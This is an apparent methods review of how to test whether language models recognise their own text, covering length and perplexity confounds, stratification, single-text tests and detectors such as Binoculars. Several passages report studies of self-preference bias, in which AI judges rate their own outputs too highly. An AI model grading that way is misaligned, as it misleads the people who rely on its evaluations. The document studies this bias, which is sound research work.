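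Models also follow length instructions imperfectly. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, wanted summaries that closely matched human ones from BBC news. They asked four models for one sentence, or two at most, within a given word range. The human summaries averaged 25.7 tokens, while those from Llama 3.2 1B averaged 27.1, Llama 3.1 8B 31.0 and Ministral 3 8B 44.0.

Even a small difference in average length can matter. The standard deviation of length was 8.85 tokens for the human summaries and 4.36 for those by Llama 3.1 8B. If human and model lengths were normally distributed and independent within each article, always picking the longer summary would be right about 70% of the time for Llama and more than 90% of the time for Ministral.

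Matching the average lengths wouldn't solve the problem either, because model summaries can vary less in length than human ones. Under the same assumptions, a rule that picks whichever summary is closer to 31 tokens, Llama's average, would be right about 75% of the time. It is more accurate than the always-longer rule because human summaries are often much shorter or much longer than is typical of Llama. A thorough check for length therefore includes both rules.

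A tighter version of this remedy sets a length target for each pair. If the human summary has 26 words, the experimenter asks the model for 26 and regenerates the summary until it is within a word or two. This works even though the human text can't be rewritten. It takes more model calls, and the model may have to write unnaturally to hit the target.

Controlling length during writing means that the test measures whether a model recognises text it wrote under a restriction, which may differ from text it would write freely. Davidson and colleagues doubted that length-limited answers give a fair comparison between models. One possible reason is that a 100-word limit forces a wordy model to change its style but hardly affects a terse one.

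A length limit does not control what a model writes. Under a 100-word limit, Claude 3 Opus was right 82% of the time when there was a preamble, compared with 62% when there was neither a preamble nor a refusal.

### Keeping only pairs of equal length

An experimenter who already has the texts can discard every pair whose lengths differ by more than a chosen tolerance. This keeps the other texts exactly as written, but few pairs may remain, and those that do are atypical.

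Suppose human summaries average 40 words and the model's average 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. The ratio of the averages is 1.5, as in the CNN comparison. If the two lengths are normally distributed and independent within each article, guessing that the longer summary is the model's is right 92% of the time. Keeping only pairs whose lengths differ by at most two words leaves about 40 pairs out of 1,000.

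The texts in these pairs average about 50 words, which is unusually long for a human summary and unusually short for one of the model's. The articles may be unusual as well, since some stories need more explanation than others. The model's short summaries could be harder for it to recognise because they are less like its normal output, and the human ones could be easier for it to reject if people who write long summaries have a distinctive style. The filtered score could therefore be higher or lower than the score on ordinary pairs would be with the length cue removed, and it's impossible to tell which from the filtered data.

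Widening the tolerance keeps more pairs but makes length a stronger cue. In the same example, a tolerance of ten words keeps 22% of the pairs, and the self text is longer in 72% of those, compared with 55% at a tolerance of two words. The always-longer rule therefore needs to be run again on the remaining pairs, because reporting that they were all "within ten words" doesn't show that the length cue is gone.

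Ardoin and colleagues filtered texts by length when testing a *probe*, a simple classifier they trained to distinguish human-written from model-written summaries using a language model's internal activations. To check whether the probe relied on length or formatting, they converted the summaries to lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length. The summaries in these pairs differed in length by fewer than 22 characters, or about four words.

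The probe's accuracy hardly moved, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.47 percentage points to a gain of 0.31 across all the articles and five separate news topics. The activations therefore contain plenty of information about authorship besides length. But the researchers trained the probe on labelled examples, so this doesn't show that a language model uses the same information when asked which text it wrote, and it could still choose the longer one.

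### Cutting both texts to the same length

Cutting keeps more pairs than filtering. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a length that is shorter than nearly all of the texts.
2. Discard any pair in which either text is already at or below that length.
3. Cut both texts to the chosen length.
4. Run the always-longer rule again, using characters, words and tokens in turn.

Trimming only the longer text to match the shorter replaces the length cue with another that is about as informative. On CNN, the trimmed text would be the self text in 98% of pairs. It would often stop in the middle of a sentence, while the human summary would have a proper ending. A rule that picked the text with the broken ending could then be right almost as often as a rule that picked the longer text was before trimming. Ackerman and Panickssery avoided this by trimming all their texts.

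The second step matters for the same reason, since a text already shorter than the chosen length would keep its ending. If the texts vary a lot in length, a single cut-off either loses many pairs or leaves very little of the long texts. The cut-off can instead be set separately for each pair, for example at 90% of the shorter text's length. Both texts then lose their endings, and pairs of long texts keep most of their content.

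#### What a cut destroys

Cutting texts to the same length removes conclusions, closing phrases and any sign of how the author planned the whole text. In a summary, it also removes some of the facts the author chose to include, which a judge with the source article could use as evidence. The longer text also loses more. When the self text is 1.5 times as long as the other text, matching their lengths removes at least a third of the self text and possibly very little of the other.

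Ackerman and Panickssery also showed Llama 3 single texts without the source article or the instructions. With texts of about 400 tokens, it was right 65.6% of the time on continuations and 62.3% on forum answers. On the much shorter CNN and DOLLY summaries, it was not significantly better than chance, and on single-sentence XSUM summaries it scored 40.6%, significantly below chance. The longer texts were also more natural in style, so length may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, the gap suggests that cutting a 30-word summary could leave too little text for a fair test.

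More text doesn't always improve accuracy. *Know Thyself?* compared texts of about 100 and 500 words, shown one at a time. Mean accuracy fell from 82.1% on the shorter texts to 72.3% on the longer ones. A model that always denied authorship would have scored 90%. *Know Thyself?* attributes the fall to more biased answers on longer texts. So a lower score after texts are shortened isn't necessarily due to lost evidence.

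If a model does worse on truncated texts, an additional condition can help show whether the cause is the missing text or the missing length cue. Suppose the self text has 60 words and the other has 40. The main test cuts both to 36 words. The additional condition cuts the self text to 36 and the other to 24, which keeps the original ratio of 1.5. The self text is identical in both conditions, and both texts are cut off in each. If the model does better when the lengths differ, it is probably using relative length. If it does equally badly in both conditions but well on the full texts, the missing text is the more likely cause.

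#### Characters, words and tokens

Two texts can have the same length in characters but different lengths in words or tokens. A 200-character text has about 33 words if they average six characters, including the space, and 40 if they average five. Token counts depend on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. Rare words and names often become several tokens, so a summary full of names may have more tokens than another summary with the same number of words.

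Papers control length in different units. Davidson and colleagues set limits in words, Ackerman and Panickssery cut texts by character, and Ardoin and colleagues reported average lengths in tokens but filtered by character. Matching texts in one unit can leave a strong cue in another. If both texts in each pair have 200 characters but the model's own text has fewer words in 70% of pairs, picking the text with fewer words is right 70% of the time.

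A language model receives its input as tokens, so its own tokenizer is a natural first choice for measuring length. But its preference could also depend on the number of sentences or lines, which matters for CNN summaries because they consist of several short highlights. The practical solution is to match the texts on one unit and report the cue-only baseline for the others.

### Scoring longer and shorter self texts separately

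The last remedy, *stratification*, changes only the analysis. The experimenter divides the pairs into those in which the self text is longer and those in which it is shorter, then calculates accuracy in each group. Averaging the two accuracies gives both groups equal weight, however many pairs each contains.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pairs, the model's own text is the longer one in 80%. The model identifies its own text in 85% of those pairs and in 35% of the rest.

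| | Self text longer (800 pairs) | Self text shorter (200 pairs) | Raw score | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 85% | 35% | 75% | 60% |
| Always pick the longer text | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

The raw score is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 35%, or 75%. This is lower than the 80% that the always-longer rule achieves, so it is not evidence of good self-recognition on its own. It would also be wrong to conclude from these two figures that the model has no self-recognition, because the rule fails on every pair in which the self text is shorter, while the model gets 35% of them right. With equal weights, the rule drops to 50% and the model scores 60%, so something other than a preference for length is helping the model.

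A raw score above the cue-only baseline shows that the model is using something besides the baseline's length rule. A model that scores below the baseline may still have some ability to recognise its own text, because it may be using length inconsistently.

The two accuracies also give rough estimates of c and d. Converted to log-odds, 85% is 1.73 and 35% is −0.62. Their average, 0.56, is d, the model's preference for its own text. Half the difference between them, 1.18, is c, its preference for the longer text, which is about twice as strong. A d of 0.56 corresponds to 64% accuracy on pairs with no length difference. This is a little higher than the equally weighted average of 60% because a strong length preference moves an average of percentages towards 50%, as position bias does.

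The first of stratification's two main weaknesses is that "longer" and "shorter" ignore the size of the difference. Suppose the self text is 50% longer in one group but only 10% shorter in the other. Length then favours the self text more in the first group than it disfavours it in the second, so the two effects don't cancel. If the log-odds of choosing the self text changed by twice the natural logarithm of the length ratio, a model with no self-recognition would be right 69% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second. Its equally weighted score would be 57%.

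Narrower groups help with this. For instance, pairs in which the self text is 40–60% longer should be grouped with pairs in which the other text is 40–60% longer. A regression with a length term can use the exact difference in every pair, but it requires an assumption about how the effect grows with that difference.

Stratification's second weakness is that it needs *overlap*, meaning enough pairs in which the length cue favours the other text. In the invented test, the 200 pairs with a shorter self text are enough to estimate the 60% to within about 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the self text were longer in 98% of pairs, as on CNN, only 20 of the 1,000 pairs would have a shorter one. The margin would then be more than 10 points, too wide to distinguish 60% from chance. No analysis can recover much from such a dataset, so the experimenter would have to shorten the texts or collect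 new ones. DOLLY is better suited to stratification, since roughly 380 of its 1,188 pairs have a longer self text.

Like filtering, stratification needs no new model calls, so researchers can apply it to tests they have already run. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length in their 21-model comparison, but they released their texts and results, so anyone could count how often each model wrote the longer response and split its accuracy accordingly. Overlap would again be a problem, because they used only 50 prompts per task type (100 for conversation). If a model wrote the longer response to 90% of 50 prompts, its accuracy on shorter self texts would be based on five pairs.

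## Perplexity under the tested model

Two texts of equal length can still differ in *perplexity*, the standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A language model's own text usually has lower perplexity under that model than human text does, so the model could pass a self-recognition test by choosing the text with lower perplexity. Unlike length, perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so the same pair can contain a strong perplexity cue for one model and none for another.

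### Calculating perplexity

As a model reads a text, it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens) )

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which add up to −4.16 and average −1.04. The perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. This is equivalent, on average, to a choice between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A text that the model predicted perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

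Dividing by T matters because the total log probability falls with every extra token. If the same four probabilities repeat, the total drops from −4.16 to −8.32, but the perplexity stays at 2.83. A rule that picks the text with the higher total probability therefore favours shorter texts. A 40-token summary with a perplexity of 3 has a total log probability of −43.9, while a 60-token summary with a perplexity of 2.5 has a total of −55.0. The shorter summary is about 60,000 times as probable overall, even though the model predicts the longer one better per token.

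Perplexity still depends somewhat on length, even though it is averaged over tokens. The first few tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, and they make up more of a short text. Short texts also give noisier values. If the log probabilities of individual tokens were independent, with a standard deviation of 2, the average over 25 tokens would have a standard error of 0.4, enough to change the perplexity by a factor of 1.5. Over 400 tokens, the factor would be only 1.1.

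### Why a model's own text is usually predictable

A model writes by choosing tokens it gives high probability, so it should give them high probability again when it reads them. Human writing follows a different distribution and more often contains tokens the model gives low probability.

The size of this difference depends on how the model chose its tokens. The *temperature* setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws a token, and values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. *Nucleus sampling* keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to a set total, such as 0.9. Suppose only three tokens are possible at each step, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the perplexity of long texts by different writers, calculated from those original probabilities.

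| How the writer chooses each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Each of the three equally often | 3.8 |
| The model at temperature 1 | 2.5 |
| The model at temperature 0.7 | 2.2 |
| The model at temperature 0.7 with a 0.9 nucleus | 2.0 |
| Always the likeliest token | 1.7 |

The last row shows that a model's own text doesn't always have the lowest perplexity. If the tested model writes at temperature 1 and another model happens to choose the tested model's most likely token every time, the other model's text will have lower perplexity. Picking the text with lower perplexity would then identify the wrong author.

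The experimenter should calculate perplexity from the untruncated probabilities, as in the table. Truncating to the 0.9 nucleus would give the third token a probability of zero, and any human text containing it would have infinite perplexity.

Persona instructions in the prompt can also change how a model responds to its own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured a related quantity, the entropy of a model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, entropy was lowest on text the model had written in its default assistant persona. It was slightly higher when the model wrote and read the text in the same non-default persona, and higher still when it wrote in one persona and read in another. Text by other models raised entropy by varying amounts. The paper suggests that the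 likelihood of the text and its familiarity from training both contribute to these differences. Perplexity calculated without the original system prompt may therefore make the text look less predictable than it was when the model wrote it.

Machine-written text can be easier to predict even for a model that did not write it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three recent models rewrite personal narratives and then measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that had written none of the texts. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A low perplexity under the tested model may therefore only mean that some model wrote the text, not necessarily the tested one.

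### Perplexity with and without the prompt

A summary's perplexity depends heavily on the text that comes before it. If a summary names a village and its mayor, those names are hard to predict without the article, whoever wrote the summary. Once the article is in the model's context, the names are easy to predict, and most of the remaining perplexity comes from the writer's choice of facts and wording.

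Ardoin and colleagues measured this effect on summaries of 8,192 BBC articles. They scored each summary by its perplexity under the model that had written the machine version, with and without the original prompt. They compared this baseline with the activation probe described earlier, which averages activations over all tokens, using *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen self text gets a more "self-like" score than a randomly chosen human text (50% is chance).

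| Model | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, no prompt | Activations, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.71% | 100% | 32.33% | 99.99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.19% | 99.99% | 47.86% | 99.16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.43% | 99.96% | 47.49% | 99.03% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.07% | 99.82% | 52.27% | 98.58% |

Perplexity alone separates the two sources almost perfectly when it is computed with the prompt, even on summaries of one or two sentences. Without the prompt, the Llama models' perplexity is nearly useless. Ministral's result is well below 50% because the human summaries tended to be more predictable than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the BBC summaries, which would explain why they were so predictable.

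The activations therefore contain information about authorship that prompt-free perplexity does not capture. As with the length check, though, a model might not use this information when asked which text it wrote. The comparison also favours the probe, because only the probe was trained.

Perplexity can be a useful cue in a paired test even when its AUROC is 50%. AUROC compares summaries of different articles, and some articles are much harder to predict than others. In a paired test, both summaries describe the same article, so much of that variation cancels out. Suppose every self text had a perplexity 5% below that of the human text beside it, while perplexities ranged from 10 to 40 across articles. The AUROC would be close to 50%, but choosing the text with the lower perplexity would identify the self text in every pair.

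### Did Llama 3 choose the more predictable text?

Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the Llama 3 8B chat model relied on perplexity in their paired tests. For each pair, they divided the perplexity of the self text by that of the other text. They then correlated this ratio with the model's preference for the self text, as they had done with the length ratio. These are the results against human text:

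| Dataset | Median perplexity ratio, self to human | Self text has lower perplexity | Correlation with choice (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.53 | 80% | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| XSUM | 0.91 | 54% | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.11) |
| DOLLY | 0.74 | 64% | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) |
| SAD | 0.11 | 99% | −0.04 (−0.07 to 0.00) |

The third column is the cue-only baseline for perplexity, the accuracy of a rule that always picks the text with lower perplexity. On SAD the rule would be almost perfect. The model's success rate against human-written text was about 66–73%, so the rule would have been more accurate on CNN and SAD but not on XSUM.

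A model that relied on low perplexity would favour its own text when the ratio was below 1 and the other text when it was above 1, so the correlations should be negative. Ackerman and Panickssery report 18 correlations across all datasets and sources of other text. Sixteen are positive, and none is above 0.16. They also found no correlation between perplexity and the model's answers when they showed it one text at a time. They concluded that the model was not using perplexity, although it would have been a good signal.

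The largest correlation, 0.16, comes from comparisons with the base version of Llama 3 on DOLLY. This may be because the base model sometimes produces degenerate, repetitive text. Such text is very predictable, so its perplexity is low, but the chat model could easily identify it as another model's output. That combination would produce a positive correlation.

#### What the weak correlations rule out

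The XSUM result is the most informative because either text could have the lower perplexity. A model that consistently picked the more predictable text would be right in 54% of pairs, and its choices would show a clear negative correlation with the ratio. Even a correlation of −0.13, the lower end of the confidence interval, would explain less than 2% of the variance in the model's preference. The model is therefore unlikely to rely strongly and directly on this measure of perplexity.

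The correlation on SAD is much less informative because the self text was more predictable in 99% of pairs. As with length on CNN, the correlation could be close to zero even if perplexity determined every choice.

Perplexity ratios can't fall below 0 but have no upper limit, so a few extreme pairs can dominate an ordinary correlation. With log ratios, a self text that is half as predictable and one that is twice as predictable would be equally far from zero, on opposite sides. If the model preferred both predictable and detailed texts, and the detailed ones were less predictable, the two preferences could cancel out and hide a real effect.

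A more serious uncertainty is whether the perplexity calculation included the source article and the writer's instructions, which Llama 3 could see in the test. Ackerman and Panickssery don't specify this. Their XSUM texts are single-sentence BBC summaries, much like those of Ardoin and colleagues, who found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 99% with the prompt and 48% without it. The baseline of 54% is closer to the result without the prompt. This is not conclusive, because the two groups also generated and cut their texts differently. But if the calculation left out the article, the weak correlation doesn't rule out that Llama 3 used perplexity given the article, which is a better cue.

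The result comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model might have better access to its own earlier predictions, or might have learned that predictable text is probably its own. The result is good evidence against one simple explanation of Llama 3's score, but it doesn't rule out that explanation for other models.

### Perplexity and judgements of quality

More research has examined perplexity in models that grade text. A grader decides which answer is better, not which one it wrote, so a model could favour predictable text when grading and ignore predictability when identifying its own work. These studies can still show whether models respond to perplexity, or to something closely related to it, when they compare texts.

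Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' responses. They first measured *self-preference*, the tendency to rate one's own output too highly. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response.

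To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues calculated how much the two responses in each pair differed in perplexity, given the user's question. They grouped pairs with similar differences and compared how often the judge and the human raters chose the first response in each group. Most of the six open models favoured the response with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than the human raters. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges were about as likely to choose a response whether or not they had written it. Wataoka and colleagues infer that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text, since a model's own output is usually familiar to it.

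This explanation has two weak points. First, Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges, which also responded to perplexity more than people did, but the study had no human ratings of those models' own responses. Second, oasst-pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, favoured predictable text more than people did yet underrated its own responses, so a preference for low perplexity is evidently not enough to produce self-preference.

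Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether perplexity explains why judges often favour answers in English. They paired correct and incorrect exam answers written in different languages. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for multilingual grading, the correlation between the difference in log perplexity and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. A preference for predictable text would produce a negative correlation, but squaring the correlation shows that perplexity accounts for only 9–16% of the variance in preference.

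They then fitted two regressions, one that predicted preference from perplexity alone and one that also included the language of the answers. Including language improved the prediction, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Even at equal perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose a given English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

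A bare exam answer can have high perplexity under a model just because the model would have phrased it differently. To reduce this effect, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style, and calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. They acknowledge that any remaining style mismatches would add noise, making perplexity look less important and language more important. The same rewriting would be a mistake in a self-recognition test, because it would remove the stylistic evidence the test is about.

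#### Self-preference at similar perplexity

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests judges that check an output against specific requirements, such as "no commas". It measures how often a judge passes an output on a requirement the output failed. The self-preference ratio is this rate for the judge's own outputs divided by its rate for outputs of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

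For nine open models, Pombal and colleagues divided all outputs into four equal groups by perplexity under the judge. In the lowest-perplexity quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 1.03 on HealthBench, which covers medical conversations. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it was 0.94, with a confidence interval that included 1. They read the first two figures as evidence that self-preference persists after controlling for perplexity. The LiveCodeBench figure reasonably supports this, but the HealthBench effect is very small and IFEval shows no clear effect.

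The results for the less predictable groups are inconclusive because the judges' own outputs rarely fell into them. On LiveCodeBench, the estimate for the third group was 17.63, with a confidence interval from 0 to 44. The most predictable group also covers a quarter of all outputs, so a judge's own outputs within it could still have been more predictable than the others. Some of the 1.48 may therefore be a leftover effect of perplexity.

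Pombal and colleagues also grouped each judge's own outputs by length, using all twelve of their judges. On LiveCodeBench the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter to 5.32 for the longest, and on HealthBench it rose from 0.96 to 1.10. IFEval showed no such trend. Longer outputs may be harder to check, which leaves more room for bias.

For the other check, they asked the nine open judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it claimed and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78), and on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09) the confidence intervals overlapped. Self-preference therefore followed claims of authorship more clearly than perplexity. This doesn't establish that recognition caused the bias, because a judge might have both passed and claimed a program because the program looked correct.

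### Reporting a perplexity-only baseline

The simplest safeguard is to report how well perplexity alone would do. The experimenter calculates the perplexity of both texts under the tested model, picks the text with the lower perplexity in every pair and reports the accuracy. The reverse rule needs reporting too, because picking the text with the higher perplexity would work better with results like Ministral's.

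The experimenter must also choose the context in which to measure perplexity. One sensible choice is the prompt under which the model wrote its text, including the article, the instructions and any system prompt. During the test, however, the model reads both summaries in the user's message, one after the other. If the first summary mentions a village and its mayor, the second becomes easier to predict. Perplexity measured inside the test prompt therefore changes with presentation order, so the experimenter should average each text's log perplexity over both orders. Reporting the baseline for both contexts would show how much the baseline depends on this choice.

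Scores above and below this baseline have the same meaning as they do for the length baseline.

The main limit is that the calculation needs the tested model's probabilities for text it reads. Many commercial providers release probabilities only for text the model writes, if they release any. An open model can stand in for the closed one, but its perplexities measure how predictable a text is to the open model, so they can't show how strong the cue was for the model under test.

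### Matching or grouping pairs by perplexity

An experimenter can also keep only pairs with nearly equal perplexities, as with length, but this discards most pairs when the sources differ a lot. If the log ratios in Ackerman and Panickssery's data follow a normal distribution, their medians and percentages imply that about 74 of the 1,000 CNN pairs and about 6 of 1,000 SAD pairs have perplexities within roughly 10% of each other.

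Those pairs would also be unusual, because most would combine a self text with high perplexity for the model's own output and a human text that is unusually machine-like. A low score on them could mean that perplexity drove the original result, or that the filter removed the pairs in which the model's style was easiest to recognise.

Generating new self texts avoids the shortage. The experimenter could draw many samples from the model and keep the one whose perplexity is closest to that of the human text, or raise the temperature until the average perplexities match. This may work on XSUM, where the typical difference is small. On SAD, the human text typically had about nine times the perplexity of the model's, and a model sample with perplexity that high might contain errors or nonsense. The model could then reject its own text for being incoherent. Matching on perplexity can also make previously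 matched lengths differ again, so the experimenter needs to recheck both baselines.

Grouping pairs by their difference in perplexity keeps more of the data. A useful control, adapted from the approach of Wataoka and colleagues, is to ask the authorship question about pairs that contain none of the model's own text. Suppose one text in each pair has a perplexity about 30% lower than the other. If the model claims the lower-perplexity text 65% of the time when it wrote neither, and 75% of the time when it wrote that text, the difference in perplexity can't account for the extra 10 points. The groups must be narrow enough for a fair comparison, and each needs enough pairs with and without the model's own text. As with length, any statistical adjustment also needs overlap.

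### Dividing by a reference model's perplexity

Matching treats all predictability alike. A *reference model* can help separate text that is predictable to language models generally from text that is predictable to the tested model in particular. The simplest version divides the perplexity under the tested model by the perplexity under the reference:

relative perplexity = PPL(tested model) / PPL(reference model)

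Suppose the self text is full of unusual names and has a perplexity of 12 under the tested model and 20 under the reference. The human text consists of stock phrases and has perplexities of 9 and 10. The human text then has the lower plain perplexity (9 against 12), but the self text has the lower relative perplexity (12/20 = 0.60 against 9/10 = 0.90). The names raise the self text's perplexity under both models, but it is still much lower under the tested model than under the reference.

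If the two models split text into tokens differently, their perplexities aren't directly comparable. A text with a total log probability of −50 has a perplexity of 12.2 if the tokenizer splits it into 20 tokens and 7.4 if it splits it into 25. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this problem.

The idea resembles Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024). The detector divides a text's log perplexity under one model by its *log cross-perplexity*, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a second model, averaged over the positions in the text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) gives the score as

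B = log PPL(model 1) / log X-PPL(models 1 and 2)

and labels a text as machine-written if the score falls below a threshold. That study used Falcon-7b and its instruction-tuned version, which the detector's creators had found to be the best pair.

The denominator corrects for a missing prompt. *DACTYL* (2025) explains that a prompt asking for words that rarely appear together can raise the perplexity of a model's output, which is known as the "capybara" problem. A detector given only the output may misclassify it as human writing. The two models' predictions also tend to be uncertain in such a passage, so the cross-perplexity rises too. For example, an ordinary machine text might have a log perplexity of 2.0 and a log cross-perplexity of 2.5, while one about an odd subject might have 3.2 and 4.0, so both would score 0.8.

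Binoculars can detect text by models unrelated to the two it uses. This is useful in a detector, but it means that a low score doesn't identify the author, so Binoculars isn't a measure of self-recognition. In a test against human text, it could serve as a baseline for how machine-like each text is. Measuring predictability specific to the tested model requires a relative perplexity with that model in the numerator and a different model as the reference.

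The result then depends on the reference model. A closely related one, such as the base version of the tested model, may predict the self text almost as well and cancel most of the difference. A small, old model such as GPT-2 may predict all modern machine text poorly, so text from another company's model could also look like the tested model's own. Using several references would show whether the result is stable.

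Relative perplexity is most useful for diagnosis. If a model's choices follow plain perplexity but not relative perplexity, it is probably favouring text that any language model would predict easily. If they follow relative perplexity, the model is responding to a cue closer to its own habits, and it is debatable whether that cue should be removed.

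## Testing one text at a time

Some researchers show the model a single text instead of a pair and ask whether it wrote the text. The model has no first or second position to favour and no other text to compare for length. This format is also closer to some of the situations that worry safety researchers, because when a passage is inserted into a model's context, the model has no second version to compare it with.

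When a test presents two texts together, a model that tends not to claim authorship still has to pick one. When it gets the same texts separately, it can reject both or claim both. Testing one text at a time therefore replaces position bias with a general tendency to answer yes or no.

### The bias towards yes or no

Let *a* stand for the tendency to answer yes, and *d* again for sensitivity to authorship. The log-odds of "yes" are then

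- a + d for a self text
- a − d for an other text.

With a = −3 and d = 0.5, the model labels 7.6% of its own texts as its own, compared with 2.9% of the others. It misclassifies more than nine in ten of its own texts, even though it is over twice as likely to label them as its own as it is to label the others that way.

Panickssery and colleagues found strong biases of this kind when they showed three models one summary at a time. GPT-4 very rarely identified a summary as its own, even when it was, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to identify any summary as their own. All three scored lower than on pairs, and only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart with any real accuracy.

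To put these results on the same scale as the paired ones, the researchers divided a model's confidence that it wrote its own summary by the sum of its confidences for both summaries. This ratio doesn't remove a model's bias towards "yes" or "no". Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 for its own text and 0.01 for the other, while a second model gives 0.90 and 0.80. The first scores 0.67 and the second 0.53, even though the gap between the two texts in log-odds is slightly larger for the second model (0.81, compared with 0.70). Some of GPT-4's lead on single texts could therefore come from its tendency to answer "no".

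### Llama 3 8B on single texts

Ackerman and Panickssery instead counted how often the probability of "Yes" was higher after the self text than after the other text. A constant bias raises or lowers both probabilities, so it doesn't affect which one is higher. The table gives their results against human text, with and without the source article and the writer's instructions.

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model, no context |
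|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| DOLLY | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |

These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper. An earlier progress report on the same project gave a range of 58–83% for the chat model.

With context, the chat model was significantly above chance on every dataset except DOLLY. Judging from the p-values, each dataset had about 400 comparisons, so each percentage has a margin of error of about five points. DOLLY's 52.3% is therefore consistent with a small real ability, and it doesn't differ significantly from the 57.2% on CNN.

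The base model performed at chance throughout. Ackerman and Panickssery take this as evidence that the chat model learned about its own style during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. That is plausible, but post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. A base model could fail because it handles the question badly, whether or not it can recognise its own style.

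Context made a large difference only on XSUM, where it raised the model's performance from below chance to above it. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the model used the context to override a misleading first impression of these single-sentence summaries.

### Ten models and a 90% baseline

*Know Thyself?* tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length, answering yes or no to whether it had written each one.

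In *Know Thyself?*, only a tenth of the texts were the judging model's own, so always answering no would score 90%, more than the models' averages of 82.1% and 72.3%. With classes this unequal, raw accuracy is poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models consistently fail at self-recognition.

Two rates describe a model's answers more fully. The *hit rate* is the share of its own texts that it claims, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of other texts that it claims. With one self text in ten,

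accuracy = 0.1 × hit rate + 0.9 × (1 − false-alarm rate).

The next table applies this to five hypothetical models. It includes the F1 score, which *Know Thyself?* also reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and *precision*, the share of claimed texts that are the model's own.

| Behaviour | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Raw accuracy | F1 | Both classes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
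| Always no | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Always yes | 100% | 100% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| Reluctant, some recognition | 30% | 5% | 88.5% | 34% | 62.5% |
| Generous, some recognition | 80% | 40% | 62% | 30% | 70% |

The two models that show some recognition both score below the 90% baseline. To beat it, a model needs a hit rate more than nine times its false-alarm rate, so a model that falls short may still be able to recognise its own text.

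F1 is not a good substitute. A model that labels every text as its own gets an F1 of 18%, above the 10% that *Know Thyself?* treats as random. All ten models scored below 30%, but so does the generous model in the table, with an unrounded F1 of 29.6%, so this result doesn't rule out moderate recognition.

The models' answers were very lopsided. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok claimed almost none of the texts as their own, while GLM claimed nearly half. The lowest accuracy on the longer texts was 11.4%, which is possible only if the model claimed at least 87% of the texts it had not written.

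*Know Thyself?* also says that the four models that claimed almost nothing kept high precision by answering "no" to nearly everything. But claiming fewer texts doesn't raise precision by itself, because a model that claimed texts at random would have an expected precision of 10% however few it claimed. High precision would therefore hint that these models can recognise some of their own text despite a strong bias towards answering "no", although it rests on very few claims.

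The reluctance may partly reflect caution about claiming authorship. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned towards no on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty would be unwise. The standard prompt also did not indicate how many of the texts were the model's own. In a second condition, the prompt named all ten possible authors. This changed little, although GPT-4.1's F1 score improved somewhat.

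#### Naming the author

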